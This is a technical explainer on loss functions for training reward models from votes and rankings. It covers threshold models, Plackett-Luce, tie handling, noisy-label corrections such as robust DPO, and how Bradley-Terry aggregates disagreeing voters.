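| Better | 26% |
| Slightly better | 24% |
| No difference | 20% |
| Slightly worse | 11% |
| Worse | 6% |
| Significantly worse | 2% |

The gradient of the loss simplifies to

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ − b) − σ(a − Δ),

which is zero at the midpoint of the interval, (a + b) / 2. In the example, "slightly better" has a target gap of 1, "better" has a target of 2.25 and "no difference" has a target of 0. The top grade has no upper threshold, so b is infinite and only −σ(a − Δ) remains. This is exactly the gradient of the margin loss with m = a. The ordered logit therefore treats "significantly better" as Llama 2 did, except that it learns the margin from the data, and it gives the lower grades an upper limit that Llama 2's margins lack.

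Without a penalty, the thresholds can grow without limit. For example, a pair graded "slightly better" might have a reward gap of 1, in the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives this grade a probability of 24 percent. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises the probability to 46 percent, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99 percent. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever a model places every training pair in the correct interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This stops the thresholds from growing without limit, but pairs with the top grade still have no finite target gap, because the penalty doesn't apply to the reward gap.

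The thresholds also have to stay in order, so training learns the distances between them as exponentials, which are always positive. In the symmetric version, each negative threshold mirrors a positive one, so K grades on each side need only K parameters. The asymmetric version learns all 2K thresholds separately, to allow for psychological biases such as loss aversion. But "A is slightly better than B" and "B is slightly worse than A" are the same judgment, so if the order of the two answers is random, the only asymmetry it can learn is a bias towards the first or second answer. The symmetric version also usually did better in the experiments.

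A variant called the all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds −log σ(Δ − ζ) for every threshold ζ below the correct interval and −log σ(ζ − Δ) for every threshold above it, so a prediction that is several grades off incurs several penalties. The targets also move further from zero, because a positive grade has more thresholds below it than above. In the example, the target rises from 1.0 to 1.2 for "slightly better" and from 2.25 to 2.6 for "better".

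The formula for this variant in *Beyond Binary Preferences* appears to have an indexing error. It requires the gap to be below every threshold numbered at or above the grade. For grade 1 ("slightly better"), that includes the first positive threshold, so the formula treats this grade the same as "no difference". An implementation should place each positive grade above the threshold with the same number, as the ordered logit does.

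To apply thresholds to vote counts, a developer must first sort the votes into grades. They might count smoothed shares below 0.55 as no difference, shares up to 0.70 as slightly better, shares up to 0.85 as better, and anything higher as significantly better. In the example, 15:14 would then have a target of 0, 14:9 a target of 1, and 101:9 an infinite target with a margin of 3. This discards information, since shares of 0.55 and 0.70 get the same grade, and the developer has again set the boundaries by hand. Learned thresholds make more sense for grades than for votes, because the distances between grades are unknown, while vote shares already provide a scale.

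### Grades for answers instead of pairs

The ordered logit applies grades to the comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* moves them to the individual answers. Its reward model is a language model that outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single score. The first answer's chance of winning is then a sum over the possible ratings:

P = Σ p1(s) × (probability that the second answer's rating is below s),

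where p1(s) is the probability that the first answer has the rating s. Suppose answer A gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while answer D gets a 3 or a 4 with equal probability. Then A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the chance that both get a 4, and the formula counts such a tie as a failure to win.

With hard labels, training lowers the loss by moving the winner's probability towards the highest rating and the loser's towards the lowest. The scale has ends, so the gap between their ratings can't become infinite, but every pair has the same extreme target, whether the votes were 101:9 or 15:14.

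If 70 percent of voters prefer A to B and each vote has its own row, the best fit gives A a 0.7 probability of winning, B a 0.3 probability, and no chance of a tie. One solution gives B a score of 3 with certainty, and gives A a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3. Unlike a single score, this distribution can represent an answer that people either love or hate. But another solution gives A the certain 3 and splits B between 1 and 5, so one pair isn't enough to tell which answer is controversial. The model has to learn that from comparisons with other answers.

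The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers to set where their ratings fall on the scale. Region flooding tuning uses these labels to concentrate each answer's probability in the matching part of the scale. It still pushes the winner up and the loser down within their parts. The gap is then wide between a good and a bad answer and narrow between two good ones, without anyone having to set a margin. Training can mix labelled pairs with unlabelled ones.

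These labels hardly changed how often the models picked the right answer. Across four model sizes, average accuracy on four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and the labels mainly add information about how good both answers are. Forum scores are a doubtful source for such labels because they depend heavily on the size of the community.

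## Using only the order of the answers

A developer who doesn't trust the size of the vote gaps can sort the answers in a thread by score and train only on the order. In the cheesecake thread, that order is A, B, C, D, from best to worst.

The order doesn't depend on traffic. If ten times as many readers had voted in the same proportions, the scores would be about ten times as high and the ranking would be the same. The developer also doesn't have to choose a number of imaginary votes or a maximum gap. But the ranking omits the size of the gaps: A has almost seven times as many points as B, while B has only one more than C. When labelers rank the answers directly, as they did for InstructGPT, there are no vote counts to discard.

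Early comments have more time to collect votes, and sorting by score doesn't remove that advantage. SHP's timing rule does, by keeping a pair only if the higher-scored answer is newer. A whole ranking meets this rule only if every answer is newer than the ones ranked below it. Most threads don't meet that condition, so a loss that needs a complete ranking has to leave out whole answers, while a loss on pairs only has to leave out the affected pairs.

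### All pairs in one batch

The simplest way to train on a ranking is to split it into pairs and give each pair a hard label. Write rA for the reward model's score for A, and so on. The loss for the thread is

L = −(1/6) [log σ(rA − rB) + log σ(rA − rC) + log σ(rA − rD) + log σ(rB − rC) + log σ(rB − rD) + log σ(rC − rD)].

For K answers, the loss is the average over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT. The reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled, because each answer could contribute to K − 1 updates, which is similar to making several passes through the data. OpenAI therefore put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that each answer contributes to a single update. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports much better validation accuracy and loss as a result, but gives no figures.

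Grouping also saves compute. The network scores each answer once, and every pair that includes the answer uses that score. Nine answers therefore take 9 runs of the network, compared with 72 if it processed both answers in each of the 36 pairs separately. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs keeps long rankings from dominating the total loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that prompts with more answers would otherwise contribute more just because they generate more pairs. Without the division, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

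### Choosing answers one after another

The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is therefore

P = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB + e^rC + e^rD) × e^rB / (e^rB + e^rC + e^rD) × e^rC / (e^rC + e^rD),

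and the loss is −log P. With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the true rewards were the logarithms of the forum scores, so that e^r equals the number of points. The probability of the observed order would then be

101/139 × 15/38 × 14/23 = 0.17.

The observed order is still the most probable of the 24 possible orders, but A, C, B, D is almost as likely, and both round to 17 percent. Training on the observed order alone would push its probability towards 100 percent. As with hard labels on pairs, only conflicting rankings of similar answers keep the gaps between scores finite.

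Plackett-Luce describes one person's ranking, whereas the order on a forum combines many votes and is more stable. Under Plackett-Luce, A would come first in 73 percent of rankings. If the thread were voted on again with the same approval rates, A would come first almost every time. A reward model trained on forum orders therefore learns exaggerated gaps between answers' scores, for the same reason as one trained on majority labels.

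### Keeping only the top choice

A developer can also keep only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce model:

L = −log [e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB + e^rC + e^rD)].

This loss suits data where someone chose one answer out of several, such as the accepted answer on StackExchange. Askell and colleagues note that it might be better for multiple-choice questions, but they used pairs throughout to keep their experiments comparable. For HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a scene, they paired the correct ending with one randomly chosen wrong ending.

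The three losses push the scores in different directions. If all four answers start with equal scores, the initial pushes, before dividing the first column by 6, are:

| Answer | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | Top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1.50 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.50 | +0.42 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| D | −1.50 | −1.08 | −0.25 |

Plackett-Luce pushes hardest on the scores at the bottom of the ranking. A takes part in only one choice, while D loses three, and losing a choice between two answers pushes a score down more than losing a choice among four. Training therefore initially separates C from D about three times as fast as A from B, although the gap in votes is by far the largest between A and B.

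This lopsidedness comes from the assumption that people pick the best answer first. If we instead assume they eliminate the worst answer first, the pushes become +1.08, +0.08, −0.42 and −0.75, which fits the cheesecake votes better. The ranking doesn't show how the person arrived at it.

At the start of training, the top-choice loss treats this thread most sensibly, raising A's reward and lowering the others' equally. Its pushes have the same proportions as those from the all-pairs loss after removing pairs with a score ratio below 2. But this is sensible only because the thread has one clear winner. In a thread whose answers have 101, 99 and 2 points, the top-choice loss would push the second answer down as hard as the third.

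### How far to trust each place in the order

All three losses ignore how many votes support the order. If we again assume that upvotes arrive independently and follow a Poisson distribution, and treat points as upvotes, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. For B and C, this is √29 ≈ 5.4, so B's one-point lead is only about 0.2 standard deviations.

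The next table also gives the chance that the higher-scoring answer has the higher approval rate, if every split between the two was equally likely before the vote:

| Order | Points | Lead in standard deviations | Chance that the order is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 101:15 | 8.0 | practically 100% |
| B over D | 15:9 | 1.2 | 89% |
| C over D | 14:9 | 1.0 | 85% |
| B over C | 15:14 | 0.2 | 57% |

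The odds that B belongs above C are nearly even, and the whole order has only a little over a 40 percent chance of being right. A's first place is secure even if many people downvoted it. With 400 upvotes and 300 downvotes, it would still lead B by more than three standard deviations. Herding would make A's first place less certain, but it would have to be very strong to explain a lead of 86 points.

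Developers can easily correct for this with the all-pairs loss, because each pair can have its own weight. If the weight were 2q − 1, where q is the chance that the order is right, A's pairs would count fully, while C–D would get a weight of 0.69 and B–C only 0.14. The Plackett-Luce loss has no separate term for B against C, so developers can't reduce the influence of that comparison separately.

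Plackett-Luce also assumes that all answers are equally noisy. The model follows from adding random noise from the same Gumbel distribution to every score and sorting the results. Bradley-Terry makes the same assumption. Fang and colleagues relax it by giving each answer its own variance. Comparisons alone can't fully determine these variances, because doubling all the average rewards and all the standard deviations leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add rough labels for the quality of individual answers.

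### Shared answers and similar answers

The all-pairs loss treats the six comparisons as independent, although they come from one ranking. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the comparison between A and C adds no new observation. Six separate votes, unlike a ranking, could contradict each other, with B beating C, C beating D and D beating B.

If Plackett-Luce holds and all answers are about equally good, it is possible to work out how much a ranking is worth. A ranking of K answers contains as much information about the scores as

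2(K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons. For four answers this is 3.8 rather than 6, and for nine answers it is 12.3 rather than 36. A ranking of nine should therefore count about three times as much as a ranking of four. Summing over all pairs gives it six times the weight, and OpenAI's average gives both the same weight.

Plackett-Luce and the top-choice loss make a further assumption, that the odds between two answers don't depend on which others are available. This fails when some answers are near-copies of each other. Suppose half of all readers want an explanation and rank A above both B and C. The other half want to hear from someone who also cuts the sugar and rank A below both. Everyone finds B and C equally good and orders them at random. In a direct choice between A and B, people would split evenly, so the gap should be 0. With many rankings of these three answers,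 the losses learn:

| Loss | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce | −0.25 |
| Top choice | +0.69 |

The top-choice loss favours A because B and C split the votes of the second group. Plackett-Luce slightly favours B because A comes last whenever it isn't first, and an answer that comes last loses two choices. Only the all-pairs loss gets the direct comparison right here, because it fits how often each answer beats each of the others.

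Near-copies are common when a developer samples several answers from the same language model. They matter less for forum votes, because readers can upvote both B and C.

### Full rankings against pairs

The Plackett-Luce loss makes better use of the data than OpenAI's all-pairs loss when its assumptions hold. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assuming that people rank according to Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a language model, the second assumption roughly means keeping the network fixed and training only its last layer.

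They proved that both losses recover the true weights as the number of rankings n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The Plackett-Luce estimate has the smaller variance in large samples because it maximizes the actual probability of the rankings. For a limited number of rankings, their error bound is worse for Plackett-Luce because it also grows with K², but they think this comes from a loose proof.

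In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 samples, both estimates converged and Plackett-Luce had the smaller error. Its advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

When all answers are about equally good, the all-pairs loss needs about 6 percent more rankings than Plackett-Luce to reach the same accuracy with four answers, and about 14 percent more with nine. These figures come from combining the variances of the two estimates. Plackett-Luce's advantage may be larger when the answers differ more in quality. Still, it is small enough that a modest violation of the assumptions could cancel it. Plackett-Luce also doesn't save compute, because both losses need one run of the network per answer. The all-pairs loss therefore seems the safer choice for most vote data.

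The theory doesn't cover a network that learns its own features during training, as networks usually do. It also doesn't address whether people can rank nine answers as carefully as four. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once.

More accurate estimates don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers where always choosing the answer with the highest learned reward remains clearly worse than the best choice, however many comparisons there are. This happens because an answer that hardly appears in the data can get a high score by chance. They solve this by lowering the scores of poorly covered answers, and argue that OpenAI's penalty for drifting from the original model serves a similar purpose.

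### Ties

Forcing every pair into an order produces some labels with little meaning. One pair in Anthropic's data contains two replies to someone who wants a running routine: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average gap between their scores across ten reward models was 0.003, yet the dataset records the first reply as the winner.

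OpenAI encouraged its labelers to give similar answers the same rank, then dropped the tied pairs from training. The logarithmic rule for StackExchange also drops ties. In both cases, the reward model never learns from these pairs that the two answers should get similar rewards.

A tie can also count as half a vote for each side, which is the soft label of 0.5 that Christiano and colleagues used. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, uses this label for comparisons without a preference and hard labels for all others. An earlier ranking of chatbots counted ties the same way, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If B and C tie in the cheesecake thread, the all-pairs loss initially pushes A up by 1.5 and D down by 1.5, and leaves B and C where they are. Dropping the pair has the same effect at first,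 but half votes also pull the scores of B and C back together if they later differ.

The third option is to give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. The probabilities are

first wins: σ(Δ − α)
second wins: σ(−Δ − α)
tie: the remainder,

where α is the smallest difference that people notice. At α = 0, there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α = log 3 = 1.10, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The loss for a win is then a margin loss with m = 1.10, and a tie pulls the gap towards zero.

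The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If equal answers again tie half the time, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportion e^(Δ/2) : 2 : e^(−Δ/2). For a true gap of 1, the two models compare as follows:

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
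| Second wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap learned by Bradley-Terry without the ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Gap learned by Bradley-Terry with half votes | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Whether dropping ties distorts the gaps depends on how people decide that two answers are tied. Under the Davidson model, dropping ties does not distort the gaps on average, while counting each tie as half a vote for each answer cuts every gap exactly in half. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties makes the gaps too large, and counting them as half votes makes the gaps too small.

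In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove the last point for any gap, assuming that people who see no difference choose at random when the interface forces them to pick. With α = log 3, the reduction never exceeds 0.51. They correct for the reduction by adding to the loss a margin-like term that depends on the current gap.

This may not need correcting. In the Rao-Kupper example, 68 percent of people would pick the first answer in a forced choice, which is what a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.77 predicts. Correcting the gap also wouldn't change the order of the answers. The correction matters if the developer wants to know how large a difference people perceive, or trains on some datasets that allow ties and others that don't.

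Liu and colleagues found that language models trained with the Rao-Kupper tie model did better than those trained with Bradley-Terry. But other language models had labelled the ties, because few datasets included ties labelled by people, so the result doesn't show that the Rao-Kupper model describes how people judge answers.

Chen and colleagues tested ties with DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance and kept the model closer to its starting point. When they used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, adding the same pairs did not lower performance.

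Ordinary DPO was at an unfair disadvantage in this comparison because it received the tied pairs with hard labels for the marginally better version. The experiments show that forcing near-ties into an order can do harm, but they don't show that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie models are better than a soft label of 0.5, which gives each answer half a vote. The three methods differ mainly in how strongly a tie pulls the two scores together. At a score gap of 1, the gradient is 0.37 under Rao-Kupper, 0.23 with half votes and 0.12 under Davidson. Half votes are a reasonable default for a developer who has only a few ties, and they need no extra parameter.

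### Good and bad instead of better and worse

Sometimes even the order contains more detail than is useful. Askell and colleagues found this in their first stage of training, on public data, before a second stage on a much smaller dataset for the actual task. The first stage used pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

The first stage had two versions. The ranked version trained the model to score the better answer in each pair above the worse one. The binary version turned each pair into two comparisons, one for each answer, and never compared the two answers with each other. It trained the model to score the better answer higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and the worse answer higher with "bad" than with "good".

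After the second stage, models from the binary version were about 5 percentage points more accurate with 500 pairs of task data, and about 2 points more accurate with 5,000. These are averages over seven tasks, including summaries, HellaSwag and several ethics tests, and the results varied considerably between tasks. In both stages, the loss also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer. Without this addition, the first stage typically made results worse overall.

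Askell and colleagues suggest that ranked training teaches the model a detailed order that it then has to unlearn, because what makes an answer popular on Reddit may have little to do with what makes a summary good. Training the model only to separate good answers from bad ones leaves it less to unlearn.

An experiment tested this idea with 676 two-letter symbols in a random order. The first stage taught the model either that order after 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, or binary labels that marked the first half of the symbols as good and the second half as bad. The second stage always taught the correct order. The more swaps in the first stage, the more data the model needed in the second, and with enough swaps it learned more slowly than a model that had skipped the first stage. The binary labels helped about as much as a moderately scrambled order.

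This fits the explanation but doesn't fully test it, because the binary labels (good or bad) came from the correct order. Rough but correct labels did better than a detailed order with many errors. But on a forum, the binary labels come from the same votes as the ranking and contain the same errors. A stronger test would have taken the binary labels from the scrambled orders.

The finding also applies only to the first stage. Askell and colleagues still used ordinary comparisons for tasks such as summarization in the second stage. If a developer trains a model directly on votes from the people whose preferences matter, the model has no detailed order from an earlier stage to unlearn, so the developer has less reason to reduce the order of the answers to good and bad.

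## Handling wrong labels and real disagreement

Suppose 60 percent of the votes on a pair go to the first answer. Perhaps everyone would choose it after a careful reading, but 40 percent of the voters misread something or clicked the wrong button. Or perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 40 percent of the population prefers the second answer. The votes are identical, but the reward model should learn a very large gap in score between the answers in the first case and a gap of 0.41 in the second. A soft label of 0.6 is therefore right only when the split reflects real disagreement.

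### When voters make mistakes

The simplest model of error gives every vote the same chance ε of coming out reversed, whatever the pair. This chance is the flip rate. If a share p of voters really prefers the first answer, the share in the data is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The first term covers supporters of the first answer who vote as they meant to, and the second covers supporters of the other answer whose votes flip. With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.9, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A reward model fitted to these votes learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Even if all voters prefer the first answer, q can't exceed 0.8, so the learned gap can't exceed 1.39.

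Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Errors therefore pull every share towards one half by the same factor, but never across it as long as ε is below one half. Solving for the true share gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For a 60:40 vote, p is 0.60 if ε is zero, 0.67 if ε is 0.2, and 1 if ε is 0.4.

There are several ways to put the flip rate into the loss. Christiano and colleagues put it into the prediction. Their assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent, because half of the random answers happen to match the person's real preference. If the winner is listed first, the loss for one vote is

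−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

Label smoothing changes the target instead, from 1 to 1 − ε. Its DPO version goes by the name of conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a corrected loss, which amounts to giving the winner a target of

(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The DPO version of this loss is called robust DPO, but the same loss works for a separate reward model. If 20 percent of votes are flipped by mistake (ε = 0.2), the winner's target is 1.33 and the loser's is −0.33. Neither target is a probability, but an answer's average target over many votes is one. If 74 percent of votes favour the first answer, its average target is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 ≈ 0.9, which is the share of votes it would get without the mistakes.

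Label smoothing goes in the opposite direction. Its average target is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, as if the votes had passed through the same errors a second time. The next table shows the gap each loss learns from many such votes. It also shows how strongly a single vote pushes its winner ahead when the winner's current lead is −4, 0 or 4:

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Gap learned from 74:26 | Push at −4 | Push at 0 | Push at 4 |
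| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Corrected loss | 2.20 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Errors in the prediction | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Chowdhury and colleagues object that putting the errors into the prediction gives a biased loss, since its average over noisy votes differs from the loss on clean votes. But its minimum is still at the right gap if ε is correct. This loss and the corrected loss differ more in how they handle a vote that contradicts what the model has learned. At a lead of −4, such a vote has almost no effect when the errors are in the prediction, because it is treated as a probable mistake, while the corrected loss pushes harder than at any other point in the table.

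The corrected loss can also fall without limit on a single pair. Its gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of at least 0.33 however wide the gap is, so conflicting votes on similar pairs are needed to stop the gap from growing. If a network can memorize individual pairs, its scores are more likely to grow out of control with this loss than with hard labels. Label smoothing is safer for such a network because its loss on a single pair is lowest at a gap of 1.39. If voters would all agree when they made no errors, 1 − ε is the probability that a given label is correct.

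### Which flip rate?

All these methods need a value for ε, and the corrected loss is the most sensitive to it. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2 and the votes are again 74:26:

| Assumed ε | Gap with label smoothing | Gap with the corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | infinite |

Setting ε too high only shrinks the gaps under label smoothing, but the corrected loss then falls without limit as the gap widens on any group of similar pairs whose minority share is below ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known, and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

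Agreement between annotators gives an upper limit on the flip rate ε. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If every disagreement came from an error, 2ε(1 − ε) would be 0.274 and ε would be about 0.16. If some of the disagreement was real, ε is lower. A developer could learn more by showing some annotators the same pair again weeks later. Under the flip model, someone who contradicts their own earlier vote 10 percent of the time has a flip rate of about 5 percent. This test still misses errors that people repeat, such as those caused by misunderstanding the instructions.

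Training with wrong labels also requires more data, even if the assumed error rate ε is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified language model, robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. The average reward of the finished reviews was:

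| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, hard labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model. With ε = 0.4, it sets a target gap of only 0.08 for a pair on which everyone agrees, compared with 0.41 for hard labels. In DPO, the gap determines how far the language model moves from its frozen copy, so a tiny target may keep the model close to that copy. A reinforcement learning algorithm can still learn from small differences in reward.

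The experiment suits the corrected loss because every label had the same chance of being wrong. Anthropic's dialogue data is a more realistic test. With ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss improved Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2 percent over the starting model. Ordinary DPO improved it by 45.8 percent and label smoothing by 39.2 percent.

### Labels that the rest of the data contradicts

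A constant flip rate ignores that people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences for this reason. They looked for individual labels that were likely to be wrong.

One study trained ten reward models, all based on Llama 2 7B, on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders. It defines a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged across the ten models. A negative strength means that the models on average score the rejected answer higher, even though they were trained on the opposite label. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength.

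To check whether the strength identifies wrong labels, Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6 percent of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4 percent in pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4 percent in the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels in the lowest group would correct about five for every one it made wrong.

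They also divided the training data into ten parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The lowest two parts produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and the next two produced models that did about as well as guessing. The rest were useful, though the highest tenth alone did not give the best model. The remedies that worked differed between these parts:

| Part of the data | Effect of each remedy |
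| --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% | Flipping the labels helped. After flipping, soft labels and a margin together did better than either alone |
| 30–40% from the bottom | A margin helped slightly, soft labels hardly at all |
| Highest 10% | Soft labels helped considerably, a margin alone only a little, and the combination worked particularly well |

Each pair has only one label, so the soft labels here come from constant label smoothing, not vote shares. They helped with the clearest preferences because, without them, the training loss on those pairs fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think the model was learning superficial patterns.

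The margin equals the preference strength, so a doubtful label has a small or negative margin. The printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient. An implementation should subtract it from the reward gap, as in Llama 2.

On the full dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four variants: flipping suspicious labels, adding a margin, doing both, and using soft labels for pairs with negative strength plus a margin for all pairs. Ordinary training and the margin alone did best on the original held-out labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed, the accuracy of these two methods fluctuated, while the three variants that flipped or softened suspicious labels were stable and did better overall.

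Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training overfits to noise. But random errors can't fully explain their result, because memorizing errors in the training data would not help a model predict new errors in held-out data. Some of the supposedly wrong labels probably follow a pattern. Anthropic's data combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't indicate which is which, so a label can look wrong by one criterion but be right by the other.

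Flipping can therefore remove real disagreement. Suppose 30 percent of people consistently prefer brief answers to detailed ones, and each pair has one vote. The ten models learn the majority's preference and give the minority's labels a negative strength. Flipping all of those labels would turn a 70:30 split into 100:0. The ten models' scores also aren't independent, since the models share the same data and base model.

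The cleaner labels made reinforcement learning more stable. Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Late in training, language models that used the ordinary or margin-only reward model drifted quickly and erratically, while the others drifted at a steady rate. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, all four variants clearly improved the answers to harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpfulness.

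### Weights learned from trusted pairs

*Secrets of RLHF* identifies bad labels by their conflict with the rest of the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses a small set of trusted comparisons instead. The reward model trains on the large noisy dataset, and each pair's loss is multiplied by a weight that starts at 1. After some training, the algorithm calculates how a slightly higher weight for each pair would have changed the loss on the trusted set. If the higher weight would have lowered that loss, the algorithm raises the pair's weight. Otherwise, it reduces the weight, down to a minimum of zero.

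The calculation has to follow a weight's effect through many training steps. Looking only a step or so ahead made the results significantly worse. For large datasets, the method can learn a formula that calculates the weight from features of the pair, and the formula also applies to votes that arrive later. Developers can learn the weights with a small model and then use them to train a much larger one.

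In one test, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on the paper's full set of human votes from Arena. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, and the test set another 6,796. The learned weights reduced the test loss to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only drops unhelpful pairs. A loss of 0.578 was 15 percent below the loss without weights, which must therefore have been about 0.68. Always predicting 50 percent gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model's probabilities were hardly better than guesses. Some of the improvement may come from less overconfident predictions rather than more accurate ranking of the answers.

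The gain comes partly from removing errors and partly from giving more weight to votes on relevant topics. When groups of voters consistently disagree, whoever selects the trusted set decides whose votes count as noise. If experts label that set, for example, their preferences will prevail over those of casual visitors.

### What a single score does with disagreement

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes. Five voters rank three answers from best to worst. Three of them choose the order A, B, C, and the other two choose B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers B to C, so majority labels give the order A, B, C.

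A Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares puts B first. If every pair appears equally often, its scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C:

| Pair | Vote share | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can match these shares, because A beats B but beats C by a smaller margin than B does. The fit spreads the error evenly, at about 18 percentage points per pair. The all-pairs loss got the direct comparison between A and B right in the previous section's example with near-copies, but gets it wrong here.

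The learned order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average vote share against all the others. A averages 60 percent, B averages (40 + 100) / 2 = 70 percent, and C averages 20 percent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training always produces the Borda order if votes are unlimited, all pairs of answers are equally common, and the model can give each answer any score. They also add a small penalty on squared scores so that the best scores are finite and unique.

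The reason is fairly simple. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For an answer with score r, this means that

(sum of σ(r − r_j) over all answers j) + k × r = sum of its vote shares,

where r_j is the score of answer j, k is a positive constant from the penalty, and each answer counts as winning half the votes against itself. The left side is the same function for every answer and increases with r. A higher average vote share therefore always means a higher score.

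Random errors don't change this order, because a constant flip rate pulls all the averages towards one half by the same factor. By the same argument, majority labels rank answers by how many others they beat. That puts A first, since it is the Condorcet winner, an answer that wins every head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry training because it can miss a Condorcet winner. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since three voters rank A first but the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

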